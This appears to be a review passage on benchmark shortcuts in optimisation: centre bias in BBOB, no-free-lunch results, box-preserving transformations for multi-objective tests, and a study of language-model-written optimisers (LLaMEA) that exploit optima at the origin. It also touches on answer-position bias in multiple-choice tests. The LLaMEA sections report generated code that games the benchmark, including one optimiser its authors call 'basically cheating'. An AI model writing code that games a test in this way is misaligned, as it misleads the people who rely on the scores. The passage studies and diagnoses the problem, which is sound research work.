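The best fixed guess is therefore the mean of the optimum's distribution, which is the centre when the optimum is drawn uniformly around it. *MA-BBOB*, which blends BBOB functions into new ones, draws the optimum from the whole box instead of only from [-4, 4] in each coordinate. This places more optima near the edges, at the risk of pushing interesting regions outside the box, but the mean is still the centre. Drawing from another distribution would only move the best guess to a different point.

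This remaining advantage is much smaller than the original one. A solver that starts at the centre begins with a better value on average but still has to search, whereas the halving rule ends at zero and misses nearly every optimum. Long and colleagues are more concerned that the skew leaves out functions whose good regions are near the boundary.

### Measuring one transformation at a time

BBOB applies its transformations together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. Yin and colleagues studied them separately on five functions from CEC2022, a competition suite that officially has one instance per function. They made 267 versions of each function, with ten variables between −100 and 100, and compared 55 landscape features.

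The effect of a shift grew steadily with its size. Shifts of up to 5 units left most features without a significant change, while the largest, up to 100, affected nearly all of them. BBOB's shifts are large by comparison, covering four fifths of the distance from the centre to the edge, equivalent to 80 units here. Rotation had less effect, with only 17 features changing by 1% or more on any of the functions. Adding a constant to the function value changed one feature at most, but stretching the search space by a factor of two changed almost all of them.

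Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, did a similar analysis of an algorithm's results. They ran a hybrid of the Marine Predators Algorithm on 29 functions from an older competition suite, under all eight combinations of shift, rotation and added constant. Shifts generally made the results worse, while rotation alone caused no systematic loss and the constant alone changed little. One would expect this pattern from an algorithm that benefits from a central optimum, but it could also arise if the shifted functions were harder, and the experiment did not include a random search to distinguish these explanations. It also covered only one algorithm, so it does not show that rotation is generally harmless; a solver that works coordinate by coordinate would have given a very different result.

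They also found that rotation has no effect on the sixth function in the suite. Its name includes "Shifted and Rotated", but the reference code calculates its value from the coordinates before rotation.

### Why not randomise everything?

Random transformations can remove shortcuts, but computation is one limit on how many a benchmark can use. A full rotation of 640 variables needs a matrix with 409,600 entries, which must be applied at every evaluation. In the large-scale suite, Hansen and colleagues use blocks of at most 40 variables, which cuts this to 25,600 entries, and they shuffle the variables so that the blocks are not obvious. The blocks still create a new regularity, because the rotated ellipsoid with 640 variables splits into 16 separate problems, and a solver that worked out the grouping could handle them one by one.

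A transformation can also destroy whatever makes search possible. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) prove that any two algorithms that never evaluate a point twice perform equally well on average over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. This holds for any performance measure based on the values found. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must therefore do worse than random search on others.

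In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley extended the no-free-lunch theorem from the set of all functions to any set that is closed under permutation, meaning that if a function is in the set, so is every function made by redistributing its values among the points. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

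An example with three points shows how this works. Consider the functions that assign the values 0, 1 and 2 to the points a, b and c in some order. There are six of them, and the set is closed under permutation. The table gives the number of evaluations that three algorithms need to find the 0. The last algorithm starts at a and uses the value there to choose its next point, which is b if the value is 1 and c if it is 2.

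| Values at a, b, c | Always a, b, c | Always b, a, c | a first, then adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every other algorithm that never repeats a point also averages 2 evaluations. The first evaluation finds the minimum in two of the six functions. If it finds a 1 or a 2 instead, the 0 is equally likely to be at either remaining point, so the value doesn't help choose between them. Igel and Toussaint give the average for N points, of which n are optimal, as (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations, which here is 4/2 = 2.

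The loss is more serious with more points. If 1,000 points in a row have values that fall steadily to a single minimum and then rise, a solver can compare two neighbours to find which side the minimum is on, halve the range each time and finish in about 20 evaluations. If the benchmark reassigns the 1,000 values to the points at random, a point's value gives no information about its neighbours. Every solver then needs 500.5 evaluations on average, including one that goes through the points from left to right. The reassignment stops solvers from exploiting the minimum's position, but it also makes the ability to search worthless.

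A suite therefore has to preserve some structure, and that structure may restore part of the shortcut. Suppose a, b and c lie in a row and a designer wants only functions without a hump in the middle. This rules out the values 0, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 0. On the remaining four functions, starting at b takes 1.75 evaluations on average, and starting at either end takes at least 2. The middle is now the best first guess because functions with a hump there are excluded, even though no designer deliberately put the optimum there.

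Igel and Toussaint argue that realistic problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. A set of problems is not closed if some points are neighbours and values cannot jump between neighbours by the largest possible amount, because randomly reassigning values to points would soon produce such a jump. Continuous problems are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that, under a technical condition, the result holds there only in cases that are essentially discrete or trivial. These findings don't identify the right algorithm for a given problem, and Wolpert and Macready point out that structure helps only if the algorithm matches it.

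A designer can also use less than complete randomisation. In a footnote, Wolpert and Macready mention considering only distributions of problems that stay the same under a partial relabelling of the points, so that no algorithm is sure to "luck out" on its first query. In *Unbiased Black Box Search Algorithms*, Rowe and Vose define bias in terms of the transformations that leave a class of problems unchanged as a whole. They show that for every biased algorithm there is an unbiased one with the same expected behaviour over the class, so no biased algorithm can outperform all unbiased ones in expectation. Further flips leave the class of randomly flipped OneMax instances unchanged, because they turn any instance into another equally likely one. A second shift of a BBOB function can take it outside the original class by pushing the optimum out of the box. Vermetten and Rook avoid this problem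 with transformations that map the box onto itself.

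## Transformations that stay inside the box: multi-objective test functions

A BBOB shift moves part of a function outside the search box. This does little harm when a single optimum stays well inside, but if a problem has a whole set of optimal solutions, the shift can move some of them outside. Vermetten and Rook therefore studied transformations that map the box exactly onto itself.

Multi-objective optimisation means minimising several quantities at once, such as the weight and cost of a bridge. One input, or solution, dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *BONO-Bench* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2026) defines the Pareto set as all the solutions that no other solution dominates, and the Pareto front as their objective values.

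An optimiser returns many points, so a comparison needs one number for the whole collection. The most common choice is the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the points dominate, bounded by a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. For example, with the reference point at (4, 4), the points (1, 3) and (3, 1) dominate an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) raises it to 6.

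Researchers still use two suites from the early 2000s, ZDT and DTLZ, whose designers concentrated on the shape of the front, and the Pareto sets are much simpler. Schäpermeier and Kerschke point out that the sets in such suites often run parallel to a coordinate axis, in the centre of the box or along its boundary. In the two-variable version of DTLZ1, the Pareto set is the horizontal line through the middle of the box. An optimiser that has found one point on that line can reach all the others by changing x₁ alone. Iorio and Li (2006), in *Rotated Test Problems for Assessing the Performance of Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms*, found the same alignment in the ZDT problems and argued that it makes them easier.

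### Why an ordinary shift or rotation fails

A small problem on the unit square shows what goes wrong:

f₁ = x₁
f₂ = 1 − x₁ + x₂

The Pareto set is the bottom edge, where x₂ = 0, and f₁ and f₂ add up to 1 everywhere on the front. If a shift replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.2, x₁ enters the formula only as values from −0.2 to 0.8. Trade-offs with f₁ above 0.8 disappear, and new ones with f₁ below 0 replace them. Shifting x₂ by the same amount is worse because it adds points with f₂ = 0.8 − x₁, which dominate the whole original front.

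Rotating the square box about its centre moves its corners outside the original bounds. After a 45° turn, the old and new squares overlap in an octagon that covers 83% of the box. Only the middle 41% of the bottom edge lies inside the octagon, so a solver could reach less than half of the Pareto set.

Designers have avoided this problem in several ways. Iorio and Li wrote four new problems in the style of ZDT that still work after a rotation, and gave very bad objective values to points outside the intended range. The bi-objective version of BBOB transforms two ordinary functions separately and then pairs them, although Vermetten and Rook note that this can distort the front. Schäpermeier and Kerschke build each objective from quadratic bowls with random positions and, in most of their problems, random orientations. This lets them calculate the front to any chosen accuracy, which is impossible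 for bi-objective BBOB.

All three approaches create new test problems. Vermetten and Rook wanted a transformation that works on any existing problem without rewriting its formula, so they could compare an algorithm's results before and after a single known change.

### Stretching each coordinate

Their first transformation uses the Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The cumulative distribution function gives the probability of drawing a value of x or less. It rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it is invertible. Vermetten and Rook apply it to every coordinate, with the same α and β throughout:

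x′ᵢ = BetaCDF(xᵢ; α, β)

The solver proposes x and the test function evaluates x′. When β is 1, the formula raises each coordinate of x to the power α. With α = 2, the point (0.5, 0.8) becomes (0.25, 0.64), and taking square roots recovers the original point. When both parameters are 1, x′ equals x.

Every original solution still exists after the Beta map, so the Pareto front stays the same. However, some solutions now fill much more of the box, and others much less. The table gives the share of a solver's range that maps to the lowest tenth of the original range.

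| α, with β = 1 | Share of the solver's range |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 (no change) | 10% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 63% |

The Beta map can move an optimum away from the centre. With α = 2 and β = 1, a solver has to propose about 0.71 to get the original 0.5. If α and β are equal, the midpoint stays where it is. The map never moves 0 or 1, so a Pareto set on the boundary stays there. In most ZDT problems, every variable except the first is 0 on the Pareto set, so a solver biased towards zero in those variables benefits just as much after the transformation. Lines parallel to an axis also stay parallel to it.

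### Rotating a square within itself

The sphered rotation is meant to remove this alignment. It squeezes the box into a ball, rotates the ball, and stretches it back into a box. A ball occupies the same space however it is rotated, so no point leaves the box.

The equations that Vermetten and Rook print do not quite do this. They divide each centred point by its largest coordinate, which gives (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) the same result, (1, 0). The distance from the centre is lost, and no inverse can restore it. Even with no rotation, the printed equations would push every point to the edge of the box, whereas Vermetten and Rook report that a zero turn leaves distances between points unchanged. This suggests a misprint rather than an error in the experiments. A corrected version that fits their description is

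z = 2x − 1
y = z · ‖z‖∞ / ‖z‖₂
yᴿ = R y
z′ = yᴿ · ‖yᴿ‖₂ / ‖yᴿ‖∞
x′ = (z′ + 1) / 2

‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of z, ‖z‖₂ is the Euclidean length of z, and R is a rotation matrix. The first line moves the centre of the box to zero. The second gives y the length ‖z‖∞, which turns each square around the centre into a circle. The third line rotates the circle, and the fourth turns it back into a square of the original size. Running the same steps with the opposite rotation undoes the transformation.

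For example, z = (1, 0) is the middle of the right-hand edge. The second line leaves it unchanged, and a turn of 45° takes it to about (0.71, 0.71). This has length 1 and largest coordinate 0.71, so the fourth line gives (1, 1), a corner of the box. The same steps take (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

The centre needs a separate rule that maps it to itself, because both of its norms are zero. *Squircular Calculations* (2016), which describes a related map from a solid cube to a solid sphere, likewise sends centre to centre to avoid dividing by zero. An optimum in the middle of the box therefore stays there under any sphered rotation, and an algorithm that starts there keeps its advantage.

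A 45° turn moves DTLZ1's horizontal Pareto set onto the diagonal of the box, so a solver has to change both variables together to move along it. The effect on a ZDT-style problem with two variables is weaker. Its Pareto set, the bottom edge of the box, becomes an L that covers half of that edge and half of an adjacent side. Each half is still parallel to an axis, so a solver that changes one variable at a time has trouble only at the corner. With ten variables the boundary has many more directions, and a random rotation will generally destroy this alignment with the axes.

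### Random search as a difficulty control

Both transformations keep every solution in the problem but can make good ones rarer. Random search can reveal this because its expected score depends only on how much of the box maps to each combination of objective values.

In two dimensions, the corrected sphered rotation changes areas by at most a factor of two. A small region doubles in area when a 45° turn moves it from the middle of an edge to a corner, and halves when it moves the other way. For n variables, the largest possible factor is n^(n/2), which is 100,000 for ten variables. Few regions change by nearly that much, but a steady result for random search with two variables does not show that the result would be steady with ten.

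Statisticians who sample from a box by mapping it to a sphere face the same distortion. *Sampling constrained probability distributions using Spherical Augmentation* (2015) corrects for it with the change-of-variables formula, which reweights the results by how much the map stretches each region, but an optimiser's score has no equivalent correction.

A transformation can also avoid the distortion altogether. *Measure-preserving mappings from the unit cube to some symmetric spaces* (2023) constructs volume-preserving maps from the cube to spheres and similar spaces. A simple way to rotate points within a box is to make each coordinate normally distributed with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, rotate, and convert back. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so uniformly random points stay uniformly random, and random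 search scores the same on average. The method fails on the boundary of the box, where the inverse function is infinite and where most ZDT problems have their Pareto sets.

### Results on ZDT, DTLZ and MMF

Vermetten and Rook used two-objective problems from ZDT, DTLZ and MMF, a suite whose problems are designed to have several separate regions of good solutions. The ZDT and DTLZ problems had 2 or 10 variables, and the MMF problems had their default number, which is nearly always 2. For the Beta map, α and β each took the values 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, which gives 25 settings including the original problem. For the sphered rotation, they drew four random matrices and added the identity for comparison.

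They tested three evolutionary algorithms. NSGA-II favours solutions that few others dominate and that are spread out, SMS-EMOA keeps the solutions that contribute most to the hypervolume, and MOEA/D splits the problem into many single-objective ones. Each ran with populations of 10 and 100. Every algorithm, including random search, ran 10 times per problem version, with 5,000 evaluations per run.

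On the two-variable DTLZ1, MOEA/D went from extremely good results to worse than random search under all four rotations. The other two algorithms' results also changed considerably, while random search's stayed about the same.

Scoring below random search is weaker evidence against an algorithm with two variables than it would be with ten. In a unit square, 5,000 random points are only about 0.014 apart, and the score counted every good point an algorithm had evaluated, including those it later discarded. Both facts favour random search, because it spreads its evaluations over the whole box. MOEA/D's drop from its own result on the original problem is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than its rank against random search.

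The angles of rotation also fit this explanation. Across the two-variable DTLZ suite, the algorithms did slightly better under two of the four rotations, both of which happened to be close to right angles. A rotation of exactly 90° only swaps the axes and reverses one of them, so a Pareto set parallel to one axis becomes parallel to the other and the shortcut remains.

On the two-variable ZDT3, the Beta map had nearly the opposite effect. The hypervolume of random search fell drastically when α was small, while that of the three evolutionary algorithms changed little for most settings and fell somewhat only when α and β were both small. The fall for random search is expected from the table above, because the Pareto set has x₂ = 0 and a small α leaves very little of the box near that edge. The evolutionary algorithms use earlier results to choose where to search next, so they depend much less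 on how common good points are. It may also help them that the Pareto set stays on the boundary.

In the combined results, the effect of the transformations was fairly stable across dimensions for DTLZ but not for ZDT. Vermetten and Rook suggest that the strong separability of ZDT amplifies the effect with more variables. For the sphered rotation, another possible reason is that a ZDT set in a two-variable box stays on the edges and keeps most of its alignment.

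They also applied the Beta map to the objective values. The map preserves order, so it does not change which solutions dominate which. They converted the values back before calculating the hypervolume. Random search was unaffected because it never uses the values. On the two-variable DTLZ3, the other algorithms did worse under the more extreme settings, and MOEA/D was affected most. Overall, these changes had a somewhat smaller effect than changes of the same strength to the search space.

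### Steps along the coordinate axes

Vermetten and Rook trace the losses under rotation to how the algorithms mutate solutions. All three use polynomial mutation, which decides separately for each variable whether to change it. With ten variables and the 10% chance of changing each one that Iorio and Li used, about 60% of the mutations that change anything change only one variable, which moves the solution parallel to an axis.

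On a rotated problem, such steps can lead a multi-objective algorithm away from the Pareto set even though it keeps only non-dominated solutions. Suppose u measures distance along the Pareto set and v distance away from it, with

f₁ = u
f₂ = −u + 100v²

The current solution is at u = v = 0, where both objectives are 0. If u is one of the solver's variables, changing it alone leads to other Pareto-optimal solutions. After a 45° rotation, a step of 0.14 in one variable changes both u and v by about 0.1. In one direction, f₁ becomes 0.1 and f₂ becomes 0.9, so both are worse and the algorithm rejects the step. In the other direction, f₁ becomes −0.1 and f₂ becomes 1.1. The current solution does not dominate this new one, because f₁ has improved, so the algorithm may keep the new solution, even though the Pareto-optimal solution with the same f₁ has an f₂ of 0.1. Iorio and Li describe this drift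 towards low f₁ and high f₂, which they say leaves much of the front uncovered.

They ran NSGA-II 50 times on each of their four ten-variable problems, with a new random rotation for every run. On the simplest problem, no NSGA-II run covered the front, but most runs of a rotation-invariant algorithm based on differential evolution did. That second algorithm is a control that Vermetten and Rook lack. Random search can show whether good solutions have become rarer, but only a solver that does not depend on the axes can show whether an algorithm that searches step by step can still manage the rotated problem.

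Crossover, the operator that combines parent solutions, is probably a cause as well as mutation. A companion paper, *Rotationally Invariant Crossover Operators in Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Iorio and Li, 2006), tested four replacements for NSGA-II's standard crossover, which also searches mainly along the axes. Three of the four ran with NSGA-II's usual mutation and still generally did better than the standard crossover on the rotated problems. MOEA/D's splitting of a problem into single-objective ones is a less likely cause, because *Test Instances with Many Objectives and Complicated Pareto Sets* reports that MOEA/D could significantly outperform NSGA-II on problems whose Pareto sets have complicated shapes.

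The weakness had been known for almost 20 years when Vermetten and Rook published their results, and a remedy was nearly as old. In 2007, *Covariance matrix adaptation for multi-objective optimization* by Igel, Hansen and Roth introduced a multi-objective version of CMA-ES, whose mutations adapt to the direction of the problem instead of following the axes. *A Review of Multi-objective Test Problems and a Scalable Test Problem Toolkit* by Huband, Hingston and colleagues (2006) found that test suites poorly represented non-separable problems. Vermetten and Rook suspect that the suites gave developers an incentive to keep operators that favour the axes. Their experiments do not test how developers made their choices, but the suspicion is plausible, since Schäpermeier and Kerschke say that DTLZ influenced the development of NSGA-II. Such operators could also be a sensible choice for real problems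 with the same alignment.

### Robustness instead of invariance

BBOB's designers can hope for equal performance across instances because a true rotation preserves all distances. The sphered rotation bends straight lines and changes distances, so even an algorithm fully invariant to ordinary rotations may do better on one version than on another. Vermetten and Rook therefore recommend these transformations as diagnostic tools, and look for an algorithm that remains robust over a set of versions rather than for identical scores.

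This makes it harder to say when a drop is large enough to matter. Vermetten and Rook leave open which transformations a benchmark should use and how strong they should be, and they propose studying combinations next. A Beta map with unequal parameters followed by a sphered rotation could move a central optimum and break the alignment with the axes, but a Pareto set on the boundary would stay on the boundary.

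## Optimisers written by language models and selected on centred or shifted functions

Vermetten and Rook could only suspect that old test suites had influenced which operators developers kept, because nobody can rerun twenty years of algorithm design with different test functions. Such a rerun is feasible when a language model writes the algorithms. Xu and colleagues ran the same automated design process on centred and on shifted functions and compared the resulting optimisers. They also screened several hundred published optimisers written by language models.

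### The LLaMEA loop

The design process was LLaMEA (van Stein and Bäck, 2024), which puts a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm. The loop starts with a prompt that asks for a new optimisation algorithm in Python, specifies how the code must call the function, and includes random search as an example. The framework extracts the code from the reply and runs it on the 24 BBOB functions with five variables, using three instances of each and three runs per instance. It then combines the results of these 216 runs, of 10,000 evaluations each, into a single score. Code that crashes scores zero, which happened to 19% of the programs in van Stein and Bäck's experiments.

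The next prompt repeats the task, lists the names and scores of all earlier algorithms, and adds the full code of one of them with its score and any error message. It also contains the instruction to "either refine or redesign" that algorithm. The new program goes through the same evaluation, and the loop continues for 100 programs. In the elitist version, the code in the prompt is always the best so far. Current LLaMEA software is elitist by default, with five parents and five offspring, and keeps the best five of these ten programs.

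The language model itself does not change during the loop, unlike a model trained on tests with fixed answer positions. Selection acts only on the code, through a score called the area over the convergence curve, or AOCC:

AOCC = (1/B) Σ (2 − yᵢ)/10

Here B is the number of evaluations and yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of the smallest error found in the first i evaluations, limited to the range from −8 to 2. An optimiser that cuts its error by a constant factor at every evaluation, from 100 at the start to 10⁻⁸ at the end, scores about 0.5. One that evaluates the optimum first scores 1, the maximum, whatever it does afterwards. If the optimum is at the origin, an optimiser can therefore get a perfect score with a single line of code that evaluates the origin first.

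In *LLaMEA-SAGE*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this score alone drives the search in LLaMEA. Their extension also advises the language model on how to change the structure of its code, for example by making it more or less complex. But the advice comes from a statistical model that predicts the same score, so it would probably favour a shortcut too.

### Centre bias in published optimisers

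Xu and colleagues collected 329 distinct optimisers written by at least eight language models. Nearly all were the best result of a design run. They applied Kůdela's shift-ratio test to these optimisers with five and with ten variables, and used the same protocol for 330 human-designed methods from two Python libraries. The table shows how many of the methods with a valid result had a ratio above 10. It leaves out 17 optimisers that needed a separate test with far fewer evaluations.

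| | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 6 of 312 (1.9%) | 5 of 276 (1.8%) |
| Designed by people | 149 of 325 (45.8%) | 154 of 324 (47.5%) |

Many of the human-designed methods are variants of one another, but counting each base algorithm once hardly changes their rate.

Where the bias occurs, it is typically much milder in the model-written programs than in the human-designed methods, although Xu and colleagues describe it as equally strong in both collections. With five variables, four of the six flagged model-written programs have ratios below 50, and three of those are between 10 and 12. The median among the flagged human-designed methods is about 7,000. The ratios in the two groups cover a similar range, and the highest in the model-written group is 23,151.

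By contrast, the BIAS toolbox flagged 290 of 310 model-written optimisers for structural bias in tests with five variables. Most of these put many points exactly on the boundary of the box through clipping, and only 19 concentrated their points in the middle.

Xu and colleagues suggest that centre bias is rare because it seldom helped an optimiser in the design runs. Of the 312 optimisers, 249 came from BLADE, a benchmarking package for automated algorithm design. In *BLADE*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) write that they chose its synthetic suites partly because these spread the optima at random. One of the suites, SBOX-COST, spreads them over the whole box for most functions, but *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems* (2023) lists six functions whose optima stay where BBOB puts them, including f9 and f19, whose optima are fairly close to the centre. Even so,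 only 4 of the 199 optimisers from the SBOX-COST runs were flagged.

This explanation is plausible, but the screening can't confirm it. Xu and colleagues warn that the two collections were assembled differently. The model-written optimisers are mostly winners of a search driven by benchmark scores, while the human-designed ones are library code with default settings. Bias could be rare among the winners even if the language model often writes biased code, as long as selection discards it.

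### A Bayesian optimiser that sampled near the origin

The 17 optimisers in the separate test use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the points evaluated so far and uses it to choose the next one. The method is intended for functions that take a great deal of time or other resources to evaluate, so each optimiser had only 100 evaluations. The test flagged 2 of the 17.

All 17 came from *LLaMEA-BO*, in which Li, van Stein and colleagues (2025) adapted the loop to this kind of algorithm. They selected programs on ten BBOB functions and left out others, including f9 and f19, partly because some have their optimum near the centre. One of the generated optimisers still did very well on f9 and f19 from its first evaluation because it sampled near the origin. Li and colleagues describe this as basically cheating and say they excluded the affected functions from the final evaluation.

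Selection on f9 and f19 cannot explain this behaviour, since neither function was in the training set. The model may have copied a central starting point from existing code. Long and colleagues found that good values in BBOB tend to be nearer the centre, so the central sample may also have helped on the ten training functions.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting such functions instead of excluding them. That seems right, because a reader who sees only the remaining functions cannot tell that the optimiser samples near the origin.

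### The controlled experiment

To test whether centred functions cause the bias, Xu and colleagues ran LLaMEA 20 times on centred functions and 20 times on shifted ones. Every run used the same prompt and language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and produced 200 candidate programs. The training set was 12 of Kůdela's 13 functions, with five variables. In the centred group, every optimum was at the origin or within 0.17 of it in each coordinate. In the shifted group, every run of every candidate used a new random optimum, with coordinates between −4 and 4. The prompt gave the limits of the box but not the position of the optimum, so the position could affect the design only through the scores and any error messages.

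With ten variables, the shift-ratio test flagged 5 of the 20 final algorithms from centred training and none of the 20 from shifted training. With five variables, it flagged 3 of 20 from centred training and none of 19 from shifted training, where one result was invalid. If chance alone had divided the five algorithms flagged with ten variables between the two groups, all five would be in the same group 4.7% of the time (p = 0.047). Xu and colleagues doubled this p-value to 0.094 because they made two comparisons, which put it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

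That number makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. They first did five runs per group, looked at the results, and then extended both groups to 20 runs, which makes a false positive more likely, so they call the result exploratory. This was the only comparison they had originally planned, and they chose all the other tests in the experiment after seeing the data.

One of those later tests measured how much AOCC each final algorithm lost when the optimum moved. On new instances of the training functions, the median loss was 0.024 after centred training and 0.005 after shifted training (p = 0.003, uncorrected). The means are further apart, at 0.092 and 0.005, because a minority of the centre-trained algorithms account for most of the loss, including four that lost between 0.30 and 0.36. No shift-trained algorithm lost more than 0.05.

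The shift-trained algorithms also serve as a control for difficulty. They could not benefit from a central optimum during training, and they did almost as well on shifted functions as on centred ones. The shift therefore made the functions hardly any harder for them, so greater difficulty cannot explain losses of 0.30 or more in the other group.

Training on centred functions did not clearly produce worse optimisers on average. On shifted functions, the centre-trained algorithms had a mean score of 0.520, against 0.554 for the shift-trained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The harm is clearer in individual scores. One centre-trained algorithm scored 0.796 on centred functions, far above the shift-trained average of 0.559, but 0.434 on shifted functions, well below the shift-trained average.

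Even with random shifts, programs could still score too well for other reasons. In both groups, training scores were about 0.03 higher than scores on new instances, because the top score among 200 candidates is partly due to luck. Xu and colleagues also did not rotate the functions, so code that searches one variable at a time kept its advantage on the separable ones. In a small experiment, van Stein and colleagues selected programs on five separable functions only, which would reward such code even more.

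### Proposing a shortcut and keeping it

Biased code can survive selection only if the language model first writes it. To separate writing from selection, Xu and colleagues tested all 497 programs that had been the best so far at some point in a run. A biased program was the best so far at some point in 6 of the 20 centred runs and 3 of the 20 shifted runs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

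The groups differed more in whether they kept biased algorithms once these appeared. Five of the six centred runs kept one to the end, whereas in the three shifted runs unflagged programs replaced the biased ones within a few generations. This comparison has an uncorrected p-value of 0.048 and rests on only nine runs.

The scores in the centred runs may explain why the biased programs lasted. When a biased program first took the lead, the training score rose by 0.07 to 0.41 (median 0.18). Under an elitist rule, a program without the shortcut can take the lead back only by searching well enough to make up that difference.

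Existing optimisation code is a likely source of the biased proposals. Van Stein and Bäck found familiar algorithms and components throughout their generated programs, and nearly half of the human-designed methods in the screening are biased. Zero is also a common default value for new arrays. An optimiser could exploit an optimum fixed at (2.37, −1.12) just as easily, but few programs would contain those two numbers by accident.

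The experiment cannot test this last idea, because the shifted group's optimum, unlike the centred group's, was away from the centre and also changed from run to run. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues propose a third group with one random shift that stays the same throughout a design run.

The timeline also does not measure how often the model proposes biased code, because it covers only programs that had already beaten their competitors, and later proposals build on earlier winners. A cleaner test would score one pool of candidate programs on both sets of functions. Xu and colleagues leave this test to future work.

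### Where the bias comes from in the code

Xu and colleagues examined ten biased optimisers, five from the centred group and five published ones, changing one place in the code at a time. In each, a single change reduced the shift ratio to 2.1 or less. None of the causes they found was the repeated contraction typical of biased human-designed methods.

The most common cause, in six of the ten, was code that set the starting point, the centre of the sampling cloud or one member of the population to the origin. A single point at the origin is enough, because the test records the best point evaluated. In one particle swarm, replacing one particle at the origin with a random one reduced the ratio from 4,347 to 2.1.

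Two Bayesian optimisers used an unscrambled Sobol sequence, a fixed series of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do. According to Art Owen's *On dropping the first Sobol' point* (2020), the first point is zero in every coordinate and the second is usually one half in every coordinate. In a box from −5 to 5, these points are a corner and the exact centre. Scrambling randomises the points but keeps their coverage even, and it reduced one optimiser's ratio from 172,112 to 0.8.

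A less obvious cause is the velocity limit in a particle swarm. Each particle moves by adding its velocity to its position, and a clamp limits the velocity in each coordinate. If the clamp is 5 and the box runs from −5 to 5, a particle on the boundary that moves inwards at full speed lands exactly on zero. Clipping at the boundary makes this more likely. With a clamp of 4.7, the particle lands 0.3 away from zero, and this change reduced one swarm's ratio from 986 to 1.7. Human-written swarms can have the same setting. *Cosmological parameter estimation using Particle Swarm Optimization (PSO)* (2011) limits the velocity to half the search range and calls a limit proportional to the range common practice.

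The other two cases were bugs. A genetic algorithm created rows of zeros for its population and never filled them in. In a particle swarm, the restart procedure reset the best known point to zeros and then copied it into the swarm. Centred functions have their optimum at zero, so both bugs gave the algorithm the answer.

Suspicious lines in the code are not always the cause of a high ratio. The swarm with the ratio of 4,347 also started its particles close to the origin and had a clamp of 5, but changing either one alone left the ratio in the thousands.

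### Repairs with and without a cost

Removing a bias from an algorithm could also remove something useful, so Xu and colleagues ran the original and repaired versions of the five flagged centre-trained algorithms on the same new instances. The table gives their AOCC scores on five-variable functions.

| Algorithm and change | Centred functions | Shifted functions |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, rows of zeros filled in | 0.796 → 0.442 | 0.434 → 0.441 |
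| Swarm, clamp lowered from 5 to 4.7 | 0.738 → 0.416 | 0.388 → 0.394 |
| Same swarm, clamp lowered from 5 to 1 | 0.738 → 0.531 | 0.388 → 0.508 |
| Swarm with a particle at the origin, three suspect lines changed | 0.911 → 0.640 | 0.575 → 0.595 |
| Swarm with the faulty restart, reset point made random | 0.674 → 0.616 | 0.587 → 0.573 |
| CMA-ES, started at a random point instead of the centre | 0.668 → 0.300 | 0.496 → 0.231 |

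For three of the five algorithms, the repair greatly lowered the score on centred functions but did not detectably lower it on shifted ones. The repair of the faulty restart may have lowered the score slightly, but the drop of 0.014 is at the edge of what the experiment could detect.

The clamp of 1 raised the swarm's score by 0.12 on shifted functions but lowered it by 0.21 on centred ones. Selection on centred functions would therefore reject a change that makes the swarm better at finding an optimum at an unknown location.

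The CMA-ES is the exception, since its central start still helps when the optimum moves. The size of its drop in the table may be partly due to a weakness in this particular program, because a random start is typically only about 1.6 times as far from the optimum as a central one, and a well-built CMA-ES should make up the extra distance quickly.

Xu and colleagues count code that refers to the centre as a shortcut only if it stops helping when the optimum moves. But the benefit can also shrink without disappearing. Starting the CMA-ES at the centre gave a benefit of 0.37 on centred functions and 0.27 on shifted ones, so about 70% of the benefit remained. That share depends on where the optimum moves to, and these random shifts were symmetric about the centre, which favours a central start.

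By this criterion, the shift-ratio test gives both false positives and false negatives. It flagged the CMA-ES, even though most of the benefit of its central start was real. It passed a swarm from another centred run, with a ratio of 6.6, although it had the same clamp of 5. Lowering the clamp to 4.7 reduced the swarm's score on centred functions from 0.776 to 0.511 and left its score on shifted functions about the same. Such disagreements arise partly because the ratio depends only on the final error, whereas AOCC also depends on how quickly the error falls.

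Xu and colleagues give no comparable scores for the two flagged Bayesian optimisers. With only 100 evaluations, the central point of an unscrambled Sobol sequence may just be a good early guess, and they leave open whether using it is a shortcut.

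## A judges' examination: what shuffling the answer options removes and what it leaves

A position habit, the multiple-choice counterpart of centre bias, is a model's tendency to choose an answer slot such as A or D regardless of what the option says. It raises the score if the correct answer is often in that slot. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested for it by moving the correct option of every MMLU question to the same slot. LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% with every answer at A, and 41.2% with every answer at D. GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B on the original questions but lower when every answer was at A.

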